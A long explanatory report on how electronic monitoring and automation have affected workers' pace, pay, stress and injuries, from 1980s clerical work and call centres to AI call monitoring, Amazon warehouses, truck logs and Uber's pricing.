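The Office of Technology Assessment estimated that employers were using computer counts to evaluate 4 to 6 million office workers, mostly in clerical jobs, but said that nobody had reliable figures. The estimate rested on the judgement of Alan Westin, a privacy scholar, that employers evaluated 20% to 35% of clerical workers this way. In Westin's survey of 110 organisations, 80% to 90% collected individual statistics on at least some staff, and about three-quarters of those used them to judge individuals. In a separate survey of 45 large New York firms, only eight did so.

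In several offices, the counts led to rising targets. Engineers at a southern bank set a standard for cheque-proofing that was far above what the department was achieving. Management paid normal wages for the old average and bonuses to anyone who approached the new figure, and planned to raise the standard again as the department improved.

The US Internal Revenue Service invited back seasonal data-entry workers at one centre only if they had been faster than average, and it raised the standards every year. Staff turnover was very high at three of its centres. At Wilkes-Barre, where unemployment was high, workers kept their jobs but were often absent.

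Measuring clerical work also changed how employers paid for it. The fastest data-entry operators could key about 25,000 strokes an hour, against an American average of 11,400. Under some bonus plans, they earned at least 50% more than the base rate. When the insurer Equitable Life moved its claims examiners from salaries to pay based on output, they complained that they had to work much faster to earn the same amount. A few took lower-paid jobs instead. The dispute led to a union contract that let employees see and challenge their records.

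Many of these cases came from unions or interviews, so they show that quotas rose in some offices but not how often. Other cases went differently. At a mail-order firm that judged its operators by numbers alone, turnover reached 80% and orders went out wrong. After several years, the firm scrapped the system and adopted standards that put accuracy ahead of volume. In Tempe, Arizona, AT&T and its union let 100 operators who handled hotel billing run their own office. The office measured speed only for the whole group, and it was at least as fast as conventionally supervised offices, with fewer customer complaints and less absence. AT&T later closed it for unrelated reasons.

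The evidence on stress was suggestive but weak. The working women's association 9 to 5 analysed 4,500 replies from readers of four women's magazines. Of those who said a computer measured or controlled their work, 49% called their jobs very stressful, compared with 33% of all respondents. But the readers had chosen to reply, and monitored jobs differ from others in many ways. In directory assistance, for example, a computer timed each telephone operator and sent the next call as soon as the line was free. A synthesised voice read out the number, so the operator never heard the caller say thank you. Any of these features could have made the job stressful.

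Steven Vallas and William Calabro studied communications workers and found no direct link between monitoring and stress-related illness. But monitored workers had less control over their work, which other researchers had linked to illness. The Office of Technology Assessment concluded there was reason to believe that monitoring workers' speed contributes to stress, but that hardly any research had separated its effects from those of machine pacing, job design, equipment or lighting. The UC Berkeley Labor Center's *35 Years Under Electronic Monitoring and Still Waiting for Worker Rights* reviews decades of later research and reports that electronic monitoring does increase stress.

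There was better evidence that counting output affects what employers value. Irving, Higgins and Safayeri (1986) found that 62% of monitored workers thought their evaluations put too much weight on quantity, against 24% of unmonitored workers. Yet just under half of each group was satisfied with the evaluation process. Monitored workers objected mainly to how managers used the system, but few opposed computer monitoring in principle.

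### One bank, two departments

In *Upstairs, Downstairs*, Autor, Levy and Murnane (2002) studied the introduction of one technology in two departments of a large American bank, which they call Cabot Bank. In 1994, the bank began photographing cheques digitally, so that several people could work on the same cheque without passing paper around. Software also read the amounts. The researchers interviewed staff and managers, watched the work and obtained the bank's records of wages and productivity.

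Downstairs, the bank processed deposits. Each proof machine operator used to remove staples, key in the amounts, and find the error when a deposit didn't add up. The bank divided this job. By 1999, software could read the amounts on 57% of cheques, and separate groups prepared the paper, keyed the remaining amounts, and corrected errors. The computer also measured the keyers' speed, which made their bonuses easier to calculate.

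Upstairs, clerks handled exceptions such as overdrafts and requests to stop a payment. Their jobs had been narrow, and three clerks might deal with one customer's problem without knowing about each other. A customer could pay two fees by mistake and find nobody who understood why. The vice-president in charge wanted "fewer people doing more work in more interesting jobs". Managers asked the clerks what annoyed them about the work, then made each clerk responsible for every kind of exception in a block of accounts.

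| | Deposits (downstairs) | Exceptions (upstairs) |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs | One broad job became three narrow ones | Several narrow jobs became one broad one |
| Staff needed before | 67 per million cheques | 650 per 65,000 exceptions |
| Staff needed after | 53 per million cheques | 470 per 65,000 exceptions |
| Rise in output per worker | 27% | 38% |
| Average hourly pay before (1998 dollars) | $10.03 | $10.64 |
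| Hourly pay after (1998 dollars) | $9.51 for preparing cheques, $11.00 for correcting errors, up to $13.50 for the best keyers | $13.50 on average |

Upstairs pay rose by as much as 27% while output per worker rose 38%, so the remaining clerks may have received a large part of the gain. The true pay rise was probably smaller, because the earlier pay figure leaves out the better-paid fifth of the department. Some of the gain also went to different people, since the bank began to favour college graduates when hiring. Managers said they raised pay because rival banks would want clerks with the broader training. Downstairs, the people who prepared cheques needed no training and earned less than the old operators had.

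The bank cut 180 posts upstairs without layoffs, because about 30% of the staff had been leaving each year. The reorganisation alone eliminated 120 of those posts before the new technology was in use. Comparing the department before and after computerisation would therefore have overstated the savings from the machines, since most of the savings came from rearranging the work.

Braverman's account fits the downstairs department but not the upstairs one. Autor and colleagues attribute the difference to the work itself. Digital images made it easy to pass a cheque from one specialist to the next, which favoured narrow jobs downstairs. Upstairs, the exceptions on one account affect each other, so a clerk who sees all of them makes fewer mistakes. Managers still had a choice, since some other banks adopted the same technology and kept the narrow jobs. In both departments, each clerk handled more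 work rather than doing easier work at the old pace. The gain went to the bank, to customers as better service, and to some of the staff as higher pay.

### Cash machines and dial telephones

A machine can also take over a task completely instead of making workers do it faster, as cash machines did for bank tellers. Bessen (2015), in *Toil and Technology*, reports that the average American urban branch needed 20 tellers in 1988 and 13 in 2004. Branches became cheaper to run, so banks opened more of them, and the number of urban branches rose by 43%. Together, these changes imply about 7% fewer urban tellers, compared with 35% fewer if the number of branches had stayed the same. Nationally, the number of teller jobs did not fall as the machines spread.

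Customers received part of this gain as more branches and easier access to cash. Tellers spent less time counting money and more time selling services. Cash machines were probably not the only reason for the new branches, since governments were also lifting limits on where banks could open them. Teller employment then fell heavily in the 2010s as customers moved to online banking. Bessen counted jobs but did not measure the pace of work, so the case is better evidence against the claim that automation causes mass unemployment than against the claim that it raises workers' targets.

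Telephone operators lost their jobs to a machine. They connected calls by plugging wires into a switchboard, and they once made up more than half of AT&T's workforce (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2021, *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation*). Each new subscriber had to be able to reach every existing one, so the work grew faster than the network. From the late 1910s, AT&T installed mechanical switches that let callers connect their own calls by turning a dial, which moved part of the operator's work to the client.

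Cities switched to dial telephones at different times, so they can be compared. Feigenbaum and Gross (2024), in *Answering the Call of Automation*, combined the switch dates with census records and found that the number of young women working as operators fell by 50% to 80% after a city switched. They also traced existing operators from one census to the next through family trees and compared them with working women of similar age and background from the same neighbourhoods. Ten years later, the operators in cities with dial telephones were less likely to be working. Those with jobs were in occupations that paid about 5% less than they could otherwise have expected.

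Young women who entered the labour market afterwards did better. Their employment rate did not measurably change, and more of them became typists, secretaries and restaurant workers. The estimate is too imprecise to firmly rule out that the lost jobs went unreplaced, but the growth in those other occupations makes this unlikely. The youngest women ended up in slightly lower-paying work on average. Feigenbaum and Gross think employers found new uses for workers who had become available, though this did little for operators who had expected to make a career at the switchboard.

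The machine did not make these operators work faster, so their case doesn't fit the claim that efficiency tools raise targets. It also doesn't show that working life became easier. The directory-assistance operators of the 1980s did some of the work that the switches had not automated, and a computer sent them their calls.

### The shorter working week

Workers have received a large share of past productivity gains as free time. American factory workers typically worked close to 60 hours a week in the 1890s and about 40 by the late 1940s. Much of the change came between 1909 and 1919, when the share employed in factories with a standard week of 48 hours or less rose from under a tenth to nearly half. Robert Whaples, in *Winning the Eight-Hour Day, 1909–1919* (1990), attributes this shift to several causes, including rapid economic growth, lower immigration, electrification, unions and government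 action.

Higher productivity made shorter hours possible, but whether workers got them depended heavily on law and bargaining. The Fair Labor Standards Act of 1938 required American employers to pay time and a half beyond 44 hours a week, and beyond 40 from 1940. For a clerk on $30 an hour, the 41st hour costs $45, so the employer has a reason to hire another worker instead. Competing firms were under the same law, so an employer that shortened its week was less likely to lose business to them.

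Henry Ford was among the first employers to adopt a five-day week. He gave it to his factory workers in 1926 and said that they could produce as much in five days as in six. If so, they got Saturdays off by working harder or more efficiently on the other days.

The American full-time week then stayed near 40 hours for the rest of the century, while output per hour more than doubled. Most of that gain went to uses other than shorter hours, such as higher pay and profit. In West Germany, the metalworkers' union went on strike for a 35-hour week in 1984, and the industry's standard week fell to 38.5 hours the next year and to 35 in 1995. Employers in both countries were buying similar machines, so technology alone is unlikely to explain the difference.

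Office workers already had shorter hours than factory workers, so they had less to gain from the 40-hour week. Overtime rules also exempt some office jobs that involve independent judgement or supervision. At Cabot Bank, the exempt share of the exceptions department rose from about 20% in 1993 to 35% in 1998, as the jobs became broader. Autor and colleagues considered whether the bank had done this to avoid paying overtime, but none of the workers they interviewed mentioned it.

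## Call centres and handling-time targets since the 1990s

In the 1990s, banks, airlines and many other firms moved customer service into call centres, where a computer distributes customers' calls among staff called agents. Telephone companies had worked this way for years, but few banks had such centres before then, according to *The Global Call Centre Report* (Holman, Batt and Holtgrewe, 2007). Staff and other capacity make up 60–70% of running costs in most call centres (Gans, Koole and Mandelbaum, *Telephone Call Centers*, 2003), so managers have a strong reason to care how long calls last.

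### How a call reaches an agent

When someone rings an airline, the telephone network connects the call to the airline's switch, and the caller chooses from a recorded menu. Many callers get their answer there and hang up. In many banks' call centres, about 80% of callers already served themselves this way in the early 2000s.

If the caller asks for a person, the call goes to an automatic call distributor, a switch that tracks which agents are logged in, what each can handle and who is idle. It connects the caller to the most suitable idle agent. If there isn't one, it puts the caller on hold until an agent finishes. Agents don't choose which call they take next or when it comes. The system also times everything they do, so they can't hide how fast they work the way piece-rate workers did.

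Managers use these records to calculate several measures:

- *Average handle time* is the mean time an agent spends on a call, including any time the caller is on hold during it and the notes made afterwards.
- *Occupancy* is the share of an agent's available time that goes on handling calls instead of waiting for one.
- *Schedule adherence* is the share of scheduled time that an agent spends logged in and doing what the schedule requires.
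- *First-call resolution* is the share of problems that agents solve without the customer having to call again.

Short handle times and first-call resolution can conflict, which is a simple case of the multitask problem. Suppose agents hurry and cut their calls from six minutes to five, but one customer in five has to ring back for another five minutes. A hundred problems now produce 120 calls and take 600 minutes, the same as before. Average handle time has fallen by 17%, but the employer has saved no agent time and 20 customers have had to call twice.

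### How many agents a centre needs

Calls arrive at random, so a centre with just enough agents for the average load would have an ever-growing queue. To work out how many more it needs, managers use a formula from the Danish engineer A. K. Erlang. Let *a* be the load, which is the number of calls per hour multiplied by the handle time in hours, and let *N* be the number of agents. The chance that a caller has to wait is

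$$C=\frac{\dfrac{a^N}{N!}\cdot\dfrac{N}{N-a}}{\displaystyle\sum_{k=0}^{N-1}\frac{a^k}{k!}+\dfrac{a^N}{N!}\cdot\dfrac{N}{N-a}}$$

and the share of callers who get an answer within time *t*, when the average handle time is *h*, is

$$1-C\,e^{-(N-a)\,t/h}$$

This is the Erlang C model. At 100 six-minute calls an hour, the load is 10, meaning that ten agents would be busy on average. With 14 agents, *C*, the probability that a caller has to wait, is 0.174. The exponential term for 20 seconds is 0.801, and multiplying the two gives a 14% chance of waiting longer than that. The centre therefore answers 86% of calls within 20 seconds, which meets the common standard of 80%. Thirteen agents would answer only 76% in that time, so the centre needs 14.

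If a new tool cuts the average call to five minutes, the load falls to 8.33, and the employer can choose how many agents to keep.

| Handle time | Agents | Occupancy | Answered within 20 seconds | Average wait | Callers who wait at all | Average gap between an agent's calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 minutes | 14 | 71% | 86% | 16 seconds | 17% | 2 min 24 s |
| 5 minutes | 14 | 60% | 96% | 3 seconds | 5% | 3 min 24 s |
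| 5 minutes | 12 | 69% | 86% | 14 seconds | 18% | 2 min 12 s |
| 5 minutes | 11 | 76% | 75% | 34 seconds | 30% | 1 min 36 s |

If the employer keeps all 14 agents, they get an extra minute between calls and callers hardly wait, but the employer saves no wages and has to pay the vendor.

With 12 agents, the centre still meets its standard. If an agent costs $20 an hour, the employer saves $40 an hour, or 40 cents a call, minus whatever the vendor charges. The remaining agents each take 8.3 calls an hour instead of 7.1, an increase of a sixth, while spending about the same share of their time on the phone. As in the claims office, the work may still be easier or harder than before, depending on whether the tool took over typing notes or cut out small talk.

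With 11 agents, the employer saves another $20 an hour, but callers wait longer and agents get fewer pauses between calls. A caller who has to wait gets the first agent to finish, and that agent goes straight from one call to the next. So when 30% of callers wait, 30% of calls begin with no pause for the agent. Callers may still spend less time overall if the tool shortened the conversation itself, since they wait 18 seconds longer but talk for a minute less. If it only shortened the agent's note-taking, they wait longer and talk for just as long.

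The formula also helps explain why call centres are strict about breaks. In the original centre, if one of the 14 agents comes back late from lunch, the average wait more than doubles, from 16 seconds to 34.

Agents in larger centres also spend less time waiting for calls. If ten such centres pool their 1,000 six-minute calls an hour, they need about 109 agents instead of 140 to meet the same standard, because busy spells in one centre coincide with quiet ones in another. Occupancy rises to 92%, and the average gap between calls shrinks to about half a minute. Each agent takes 28% more calls, although nobody has set a new target or shortened the calls. Gans and colleagues put occupancy at 90–95% in large, well-run centres, where about half of callers still get an answer immediately.

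These figures are approximate for a real centre because Erlang C leaves out callers who give up and treats every agent as equally able to take every call. *Queueing Models of Call Centers* (Koole and Mandelbaum, 2002) describes such models as standard management tools but adds that modern call centres stretch them to their limits. The formula also omits fatigue, so on paper an agent can work at 92% occupancy all day.

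### What call centre work is like

British researchers Phil Taylor and Peter Bain gave the best-known description of this work in the title of a 1999 article, *‘An assembly line in the head’*. Unlike a factory worker, who can see the next item coming down the line, a call-centre agent cannot see the next call but knows it will come as soon as the current caller hangs up.

The phrase suggests more uniformity and control than the same researchers found. *Entrapped by the 'electronic panopticon'?* (Bain and Taylor, 2000) rejected the view that electronic supervision had left agents unable to resist. A later study by Taylor, Mulvey and colleagues, which covered nine types of work in two centres, concluded that call centres organise work too differently to be treated as all alike.

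*The Global Call Centre Report* covers 2,477 centres in 17 countries, with about 475,000 employees. Batt, Holtgrewe and Holman date the survey to 2003–2006. The typical centre had an average handle time of 190 seconds, which varied surprisingly little between countries.

How managers treated agents varied far more. In countries with strong labour institutions, such as Germany and Sweden, supervisors typically listened to calls and gave feedback once a month. In Britain, Ireland, Canada and the United States they did so every fortnight, and in newly industrialised countries at least once a week. Agents had little discretion over their work in about 30% of centres in the first group and about half of those in the English-speaking countries. The centres used broadly similar technology, so technology can't explain much of this difference.

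Within countries, pay and working conditions differed between outsourced and in-house centres. Subcontractors ran a third of the centres but employed 56% of the staff. They paid 18% less than in-house centres, monitored agents about weekly instead of monthly and gave them less discretion. They also answered 90% of calls within the target time, against 85% in-house. Callers therefore got slightly faster service, but the survey doesn't show whether they got better answers.

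Tight control also costs the employer money. Staff turnover was typically 36% a year where agents had little discretion and heavy monitoring, compared with 9% where they had much discretion and little monitoring. In a centre with 100 agents, that is 27 more departures a year. Replacing an agent costs about 16% of a year's pay, so those departures cost about as much as four agents' annual pay. If lost productivity is included, replacing an agent costs three to four months' pay, and the total rises to seven to nine agents' annual pay. A manager who expected tight control to produce 10% more calls per agent might still think it worthwhile. The figures don't show that monitoring causes people to leave, and they come from senior managers, who may see their centres more favourably than agents do.

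For *Making call center jobs better* (2020), Doellgast and O'Brady surveyed 2,100 call-centre agents in the Communications Workers of America (CWA), a US union, in December 2017. High or very high personal stress was reported by 77%, and about 70% said they did not have enough time between calls. Employers recorded the calls of 98% and the keystrokes of 34%. A quarter of the agents had to follow company scripts word for word. Some 69% thought monitoring was mainly for discipline, while 32% agreed it helped them develop their skills.

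Stress was higher among agents with more monitoring, more discipline, tighter scripts and shorter breaks between calls. It was also higher where pay depended on individual performance, and lower where pay depended on team performance. Higher-paid agents were no less stressed.

The number of calls an agent took each day was a poor measure of how hard the job felt. In the survey, it had no significant relationship with stress, while longer calls and a wider variety of calls went with more stress. Agents at one company took 58 calls a day, against an average of 33, yet were among the least stressed. Only 12% of them said someone listened to their calls at least weekly, compared with 40% overall, and 10% had been formally disciplined in the past year, compared with 25% overall. They also had shorter calls and much less fear of outsourcing, so lighter monitoring may not be the main reason for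 their low stress.

These answers probably overstate stress among agents in general, because the union sent out the survey, only about 5% of the workers it represented at those companies replied, and unhappy agents had more reason to reply. Doellgast and O'Brady cite some evidence that doesn't depend on what agents say. In a simulation by Wegge and colleagues (2007), people who had to serve customers quickly while keeping to a script had more immunoglobulin A in their saliva, which the researchers used as a marker of strain.

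### AI that listens to calls

An agent who takes 33 calls a day handles about 7,600 a year. If 1% of those calls contain a serious mistake, that is about 76 mistakes a year, and a supervisor who listens to one call a week will hear one of them about every two years. Software that transcribes and searches every call can find all 76.

*AI in contact centers* (Doellgast, O'Brady and colleagues, 2023) describes how employers have begun buying such software since the mid-2010s, along with tools that coach agents, draw up schedules and write notes. Some products measure an agent's tone of voice, speaking pace and use of the script during the call. They then display instructions to the agent, such as "slow down", and send alerts to a manager's screen.

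In 2023, the CWA and researchers at Cornell and McMaster universities surveyed nearly 3,000 of the union's call-centre members. Ameenah Salaam, the union's secretary-treasurer, gave the main results to US senators in *Written Comments for AI Insight Forum on Workforce*. Most respondents said automated feedback made their stress worse, and similar shares said it did not improve customer service or make the work fairer, easier or more interesting. Greater use of AI tools was associated with faster work, more discipline and lower job satisfaction.

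By contrast, agents who had tools that find product or customer information, or that help with training, were more satisfied with their jobs. A tool that finds the right page saves the agent a search while the customer waits. A study of 5,172 support agents found that an AI assistant that suggested replies also raised output. Automated feedback, however, gives the agent one more thing to attend to during the call, and it can be wrong. Some CWA members said that the prompts recommended solutions that broke company policy, so an agent could face discipline for following them.

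The same software can affect agents differently depending on how employers use it. Partnership on AI, a non-profit organisation, interviewed customer service agents in India for *AI and Job Quality*. Some employers told agents to treat the software's prompts as suggestions, while others expected them to follow the prompts almost always. Some used the software's scores only for coaching, while others included them in performance reviews. Agents felt more in control of their work where they could overrule the software. They also said that automatic data entry had reduced eye strain and pain in their wrists and hands, but that the job had become less intellectually challenging.

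In 34 interviews with telecoms call-centre workers in Britain and Greece, Dencik, Brand and Metcalfe (2026) found that interviewees worried about new technology but often blamed business models, company culture and their relationships with managers more than the technology itself.

AI also changes which calls reach an agent. Suppose a centre gets 40 simple calls of three minutes and 60 difficult ones of eight, for an average of six minutes. If a chatbot takes over the simple calls, the agents' average rises to eight minutes without anyone working more slowly. An employer that keeps the handle-time target at six minutes is in effect requiring agents to shorten difficult calls by a quarter on average. Even if the employer raises the target to eight, agents lose the easy calls that gave them some relief.

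Sean O'Brady said in an interview about his research on unions and call centres that AI handles the simple requests, and that customers who have already failed with a chatbot are in a worse mood when they reach an agent (*Angry callers, complex calls*, Isaacs, 2026). A union federation surveyed 168 call-centre workers in South Korea and found that the average number of complaints rose from 8.55 a day before AI to 10.08 afterwards, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. Only 1.5% of respondents said that their employer had consulted workers about the change.

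Most of the evidence on AI monitoring comes from unionised workplaces and workers' self-reports. In *Activist Alert! Help Fight AI*, the CWA asked members to take a survey by Doellgast and O'Brady and told them their answers would help the union bargain. This gave members a reason to stress the harm, but it doesn't easily explain why they rated information and training tools well. Agents without a union might report worse conditions, since they have no contract to limit how their employer uses monitoring data.

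### Contract clauses on time and discipline

Some union contracts try to keep part of the saved time for agents. Salaam says that CWA contracts guarantee agents time between calls for complex problems and administrative work. In the staffing example, if the tool cuts calls to five minutes and the contract guarantees one minute after each, every call still occupies an agent for six minutes. The centre still needs 14 agents to meet its standard, so the agents keep all the saved time and the employer can't cut the two posts. A guarantee of 30 seconds would require 13 agents and split the saved time between the agents and the employer.

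Agents need the guaranteed minute even when the average gap between calls is more than two minutes, because the gaps are uneven and agents get no pause when callers are queuing, which is when they are most likely to need one. The employer can also get around the clause by counting note-writing as the guaranteed minute, so a contract has to say what the time is for.

Other CWA clauses require notice before monitoring, limit its extent and reserve the results for coaching instead of discipline. These clauses can also weaken the ratchet, because if a manager can't punish an agent for averaging seven minutes, a six-minute target loses much of its force, although it may still affect bonuses or promotion. O'Brady mentions an agreement that forbids managers to search calls for keywords, and workplaces in Germany and Italy where employers can monitor teams but not individuals. *Negotiating limits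 on algorithmic management in digitalised services* describes how worker representatives at two similar telecoms companies in Germany and Norway used long-established bargaining rights to protect agents' privacy.

The effect of these clauses is much less certain. In *How It's Done* (2024), a publication of the utility workers' union UWUA, an agent at an American water company recalls that after the call centre unionised in 2005, the union got managers to put quality ahead of the number of calls. In the Global Call Centre survey, turnover was 14% a year in centres with union coverage and 24% in those without. But in several countries the centres with union coverage also paid more, and in-house centres were more likely to have a union, so the clauses may explain only a small part of the difference.

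The political scientist Alexander Hertel-Fernandez surveyed 1,634 American union members in many industries in early 2025. In Equitable Growth's *How union contracts are protecting U.S. workers from automated management and surveillance* (2026), he reports that 38% said their contract had at least one clause on automated management or monitoring, and 42% didn't know. The most common clause, which 23% reported, only required employers to tell workers about new tools. Members who reported a clause of any kind were more likely to say they understood the technology and had a say in how their employer used it, though this may simply be because members who take an interest in technology are more likely to know what is in their contract. The survey did not test whether the clauses slowed the pace of work or reduced stress.

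*Contested Automation* (2026) examines how unions in call centres resist the harm that AI does to job quality, and treats the outcome as dependent on workers' power as well as the technology. O'Brady describes how that power has weakened in dismissal cases. A unionised employer usually needs just cause to fire someone, and a union could once defend an agent over one bad call by pointing to a good year. Now a manager who wants to remove an agent, perhaps one who complained or took a lot of leave, can use AI transcripts to collect every mistake the agent has made. Even the best agents make mistakes, and O'Brady says arbitrators often fail to see that the employer singled someone out.

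Agents also have to be willing to enforce a clause. O'Brady found that those who work from home file fewer grievances because they fear being called back to the office.

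## Algorithmic management of warehouse, delivery and driving work since 2010

In a call centre, a computer assigns and times the calls, and a supervisor usually decides what to do about the results. Since about 2010, companies have used similar systems to manage people who pack goods, deliver meals or drive passengers, and the software has taken over more of the supervisor's job, including setting pay and starting disciplinary action. MindLounge's *Is the algorithm your boss?* (2026) reports that the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) calls this algorithmic management, which it defines as software that fully or partly automates assigning, monitoring and evaluating work.

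### How a warehouse sets the pace

Amazon's American warehouses are the best-documented case, largely because the US Senate HELP Committee spent 18 months investigating them. Its report, *The “Injury-Productivity Trade-off”* (2024), written by the majority staff under Senator Bernie Sanders, draws on interviews with 135 workers and more than 1,400 documents, photographs and videos that workers supplied. Amazon provided only 285 documents, so the report depends heavily on people who chose to come forward.

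A warehouse worker logs in at a workstation and scans each item before storing, picking or packing it, so the system records who handled what and when. From these records it calculates items per hour, which Amazon calls the worker's rate, and the average seconds between scans, or takt time. It also totals the time when the worker scans nothing.

Managers compare these figures with an expected rate, which varies with the building, the job and the season. Workers at robotic sites told the committee they were expected to put away up to 350 items an hour or pick out up to 450. Those who sealed small items in envelopes had to do as many as 600 an hour, or one every six seconds.

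For one storing job, a manager's screen showed targets of 250 items an hour and 12 seconds between scans. At 12 seconds each, 250 items take 50 minutes, which leaves ten minutes an hour for stretching, going to the toilet or dealing with a jammed machine. But another worker said such pauses counted towards his 13-second average. If they counted here too, the worker would have to store 300 items an hour to average 12 seconds, and could pause only by working faster the rest of the time.

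Amazon told the committee that it records "unknown idle time" when a worker is logged off for at least 30 minutes in total without a valid reason, or is logged on but inactive. One worker built up 48 minutes of it in under five hours and told a manager it was spent on several trips to the toilet. The manager excused 14 minutes, and the worker got a written warning for the other 34.

Amazon has a separate disciplinary process for slow work. Each week, it compares people doing the same job in the same building, and the slowest 5% may face discipline. Repeated discipline leads to dismissal, although Amazon says this is rare. In 2020, the process applied only to workers who were both in the slowest 5% and working at half the expected rate or less, but the committee could not establish whether that limit still held.

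Workers who beat the expected rate earn no more, though some sites have given small prizes such as vending machine coins. Many workstations have games in which a worker advances by scanning faster. In an internal audit tool, Amazon told managers to check that the games were running and stated that workers who used them became 20% more productive over time. The company replied that the games are voluntary and not meant to make people work faster.

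Amazon also denies having fixed quotas. It says its expectations reflect what a site's team is actually achieving in a given week, so it asks only for what the vast majority have shown they can do. A standard set this way creates a ratchet effect. Suppose a hundred workers average 250 items an hour and a better scanner lets them all reach 275. The expected rate then rises to about 275, and five of them are still the slowest 5%. The team could keep the saved time only if nearly everyone held back, which Cardella and Depew's envelope stuffers managed only when they could talk in private. A team that slowed down together would also lower the standard, and a rule that spares anyone above half the expected rate would make the standard much less threatening.

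### Robots and injuries

In Amazon's older warehouses, pickers walked between the shelves. In 2012, the company began acquiring and installing robots that carry the shelves to the picker. In a 2020 investigation for the news organisation Reveal, the journalist Will Evans reported that pickers who used to handle about 100 items an hour then had to handle up to 400. Pickers walked much less, but Amazon raised its targets to use up the time saved, so they made the same reaching and turning movements up to four times as often.

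Evans also obtained internal injury records and found that from 2016 to 2019, serious injuries were more than 50% more common at robotic warehouses than at others. *Lucy and the Chocolate Factory* (Burtch, Greenwood and Ravindran, 2025) compared injury data from Amazon sites with and without robots and estimated that robots reduced severe injuries by 40% but increased less severe ones by 77%. This could be because robots prevent falls and collisions, while faster repetition strains more backs and shoulders. The two results on serious injuries may differ partly because Evans counted an injury as serious even if it led only to lighter duties.

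American employers must record any work injury that needs more than first aid. The Senate HELP Committee used these records to calculate Amazon's injury rate and compared it with official averages for warehouses with at least 1,000 workers.

| Year | Injuries per 100 full-time workers, Amazon | Injuries per 100 full-time workers, all large warehouses |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 9.01 | 5.8 |
| 2020 | 6.59 | 5.5 |
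| 2021 | 7.64 | 6.7 |
| 2022 | 6.97 | 6.8 |
| 2023 | 6.54 | 5.4 |

Amazon prefers to be compared with other large warehouses because the buildings in its warehousing figures average 1,400 workers. The committee objected that this mostly compares Amazon with itself, since the company runs 168 of the country's 255 large warehouses and employs nearly 80% of their workers. Warehouses of all sizes averaged 4.8 injuries in 2023. When the committee left Amazon out of the average, Amazon's rate was nearly double that of other warehouses in each year from 2017 to 2023.

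Amazon says its injury rate fell by 28% between 2019 and 2023. But 2019 was an unusually bad year, with a rate 24% higher than in 2017, and the fall since 2017 is about 10%. Amazon also reports a 75% drop since 2019 in injuries that keep a worker off work for at least a day. That would be a large improvement if the injuries became milder, but the figure also falls when an employer gives injured people light duties instead of sending them home.

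Amazon's main argument is that speed can't be causing injuries, because injuries fell while deliveries got faster. But it attributes the faster deliveries to keeping stock closer to customers and cutting steps, not to people working harder. If that is right, delivery times are a poor measure of how fast people were working, and the trend can't show whether a faster pace injures them.

Workers at Amazon's warehouses have more recorded injuries than workers at other companies' warehouses, but comparing sites can't show why. The sites differ in what they handle, how long shifts are, how many staff are new and how carefully managers record injuries. Comparing the same building at different times of year removes some of these differences. The Senate HELP Committee's *Peak Seasons, Peak Injuries* (2024) describes Amazon's warehouses as especially dangerous around its Prime Day sale and the winter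 holidays. But those weeks bring longer hours and temporary staff as well as more work, so the extra work may not be the only cause.

Amazon's pandemic policies provide better evidence because they changed the rules at the same sites. The company stopped disciplining people for slow work and gave them more time off. An internal team called Project Soteria studied both policies, found that each lowered the risk of injury, and asked to make them permanent. Senior leaders refused, citing the effect on productivity and on-time delivery. A second internal project, Elderwand, calculated how many times per shift a picker could repeat the same movements before the risk of back injury rose, but Amazon declined to impose that limit.

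Amazon says that its own economists found Soteria's methods flawed, and that the forced breaks tested in Elderwand didn't work. It also cites a case in Washington state, where regulators had accused it of endangering workers. After six weeks of testimony, a judge ruled that the state had not established that the pace of work was hazardous, and the ruling survived an appeal. The ruling doesn't show that the pace was safe, and Amazon had a financial interest in disputing Soteria's findings. Still, much else changed in warehouses during the pandemic. Pace probably contributes to Amazon's injuries, but the evidence doesn't show how much.

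### Electronic logs in lorries

Monitoring can also enforce limits on working hours. American lorry drivers may generally drive for at most 11 hours, within a 14-hour window, before taking ten hours off. Drivers used to record their hours on paper, which made it easy to leave some out. From December 2017, the federal government required most drivers to record them with an electronic device connected to the engine.

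Scott, Balthrop and Miller (2021), in *Unintended Responses to IT-Enabled Monitoring*, used inspection and accident records to study the effects of requiring electronic logs. Many large haulage firms already had them, so the requirement mainly affected small firms, which the researchers compared with large ones. Drivers began obeying the hours rules much more closely. But accidents at small firms did not fall relative to those at large ones, and inspectors caught more of the small firms' drivers speeding or driving unsafely in other ways.

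Long-haul drivers are often paid by the mile, so a limit on hours gives them a reason to hurry. Suppose a driver has 660 miles to cover at 60 miles an hour, which takes the full 11 hours allowed, and then loses half an hour in a traffic jam. A driver with a paper log can arrive half an hour late and still write down 11 hours, but one with an electronic log has to average 63 miles an hour for the rest of the trip or stop short of the destination.

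This resembles the multitask problem, except that the monitoring enforces a limit instead of rewarding output. The device measures hours, while drivers are paid by the mile and nobody continuously measures how carefully they drive. Drivers may still have gained from the logs in ways accident figures don't show, since dispatchers can no longer press them to falsify their hours.

### How ride-hailing apps set fares and pay

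A warehouse that pays by the hour loses money when a worker stands idle, so it tracks idle minutes. Uber is a platform, a company whose app matches clients with workers, and in Britain it pays drivers only from when they accept a trip until the passenger gets out. Having more drivers waiting nearby makes pickups quicker at no extra cost to Uber.

*Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It* (Binns, Stein and colleagues, 2025) describes how Uber changed its British pricing. Fares used to depend on time and distance, and Uber kept a fixed share, first 20% and later 25%, which left the driver £15 of a £20 fare. In early 2023, Uber introduced dynamic pricing in London. The app now calculates the passenger's price and the driver's pay separately before the trip, using factors such as location, time and the chance that someone will cancel.

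The passenger's fare and the driver's pay can therefore vary independently. If a passenger accepts a fare of £24 and a driver accepts £14, Uber keeps £10, or 42% of the fare. If the passenger will pay only £16 and the app has to offer £17 to find a driver, Uber loses £1. Drivers can't see the fare, and Uber forbids them to ask the passenger.

Binns and colleagues worked with Worker Info Exchange, an organisation that helps drivers use their legal right to a copy of their data, to obtain records of 1.5 million trips by 258 drivers between 2016 and 2024. Drivers earned an average of £22.20 for each hour logged in and available in the year before dynamic pricing, and £19.06 in the year after, a fall of 14%. Both figures are adjusted for inflation and are before fuel, insurance and other costs.

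Most of that fall seems to come from drivers waiting more. Hourly pay for time spent on a trip or driving to a pickup fell 3%, from £37.01 to £35.91. Together, the two measures imply that this time made up about 60% of drivers' logged-in hours before the change and 53% after it. If that share had stayed at 60%, hourly pay would have fallen by about 70 pence instead of £3.14.

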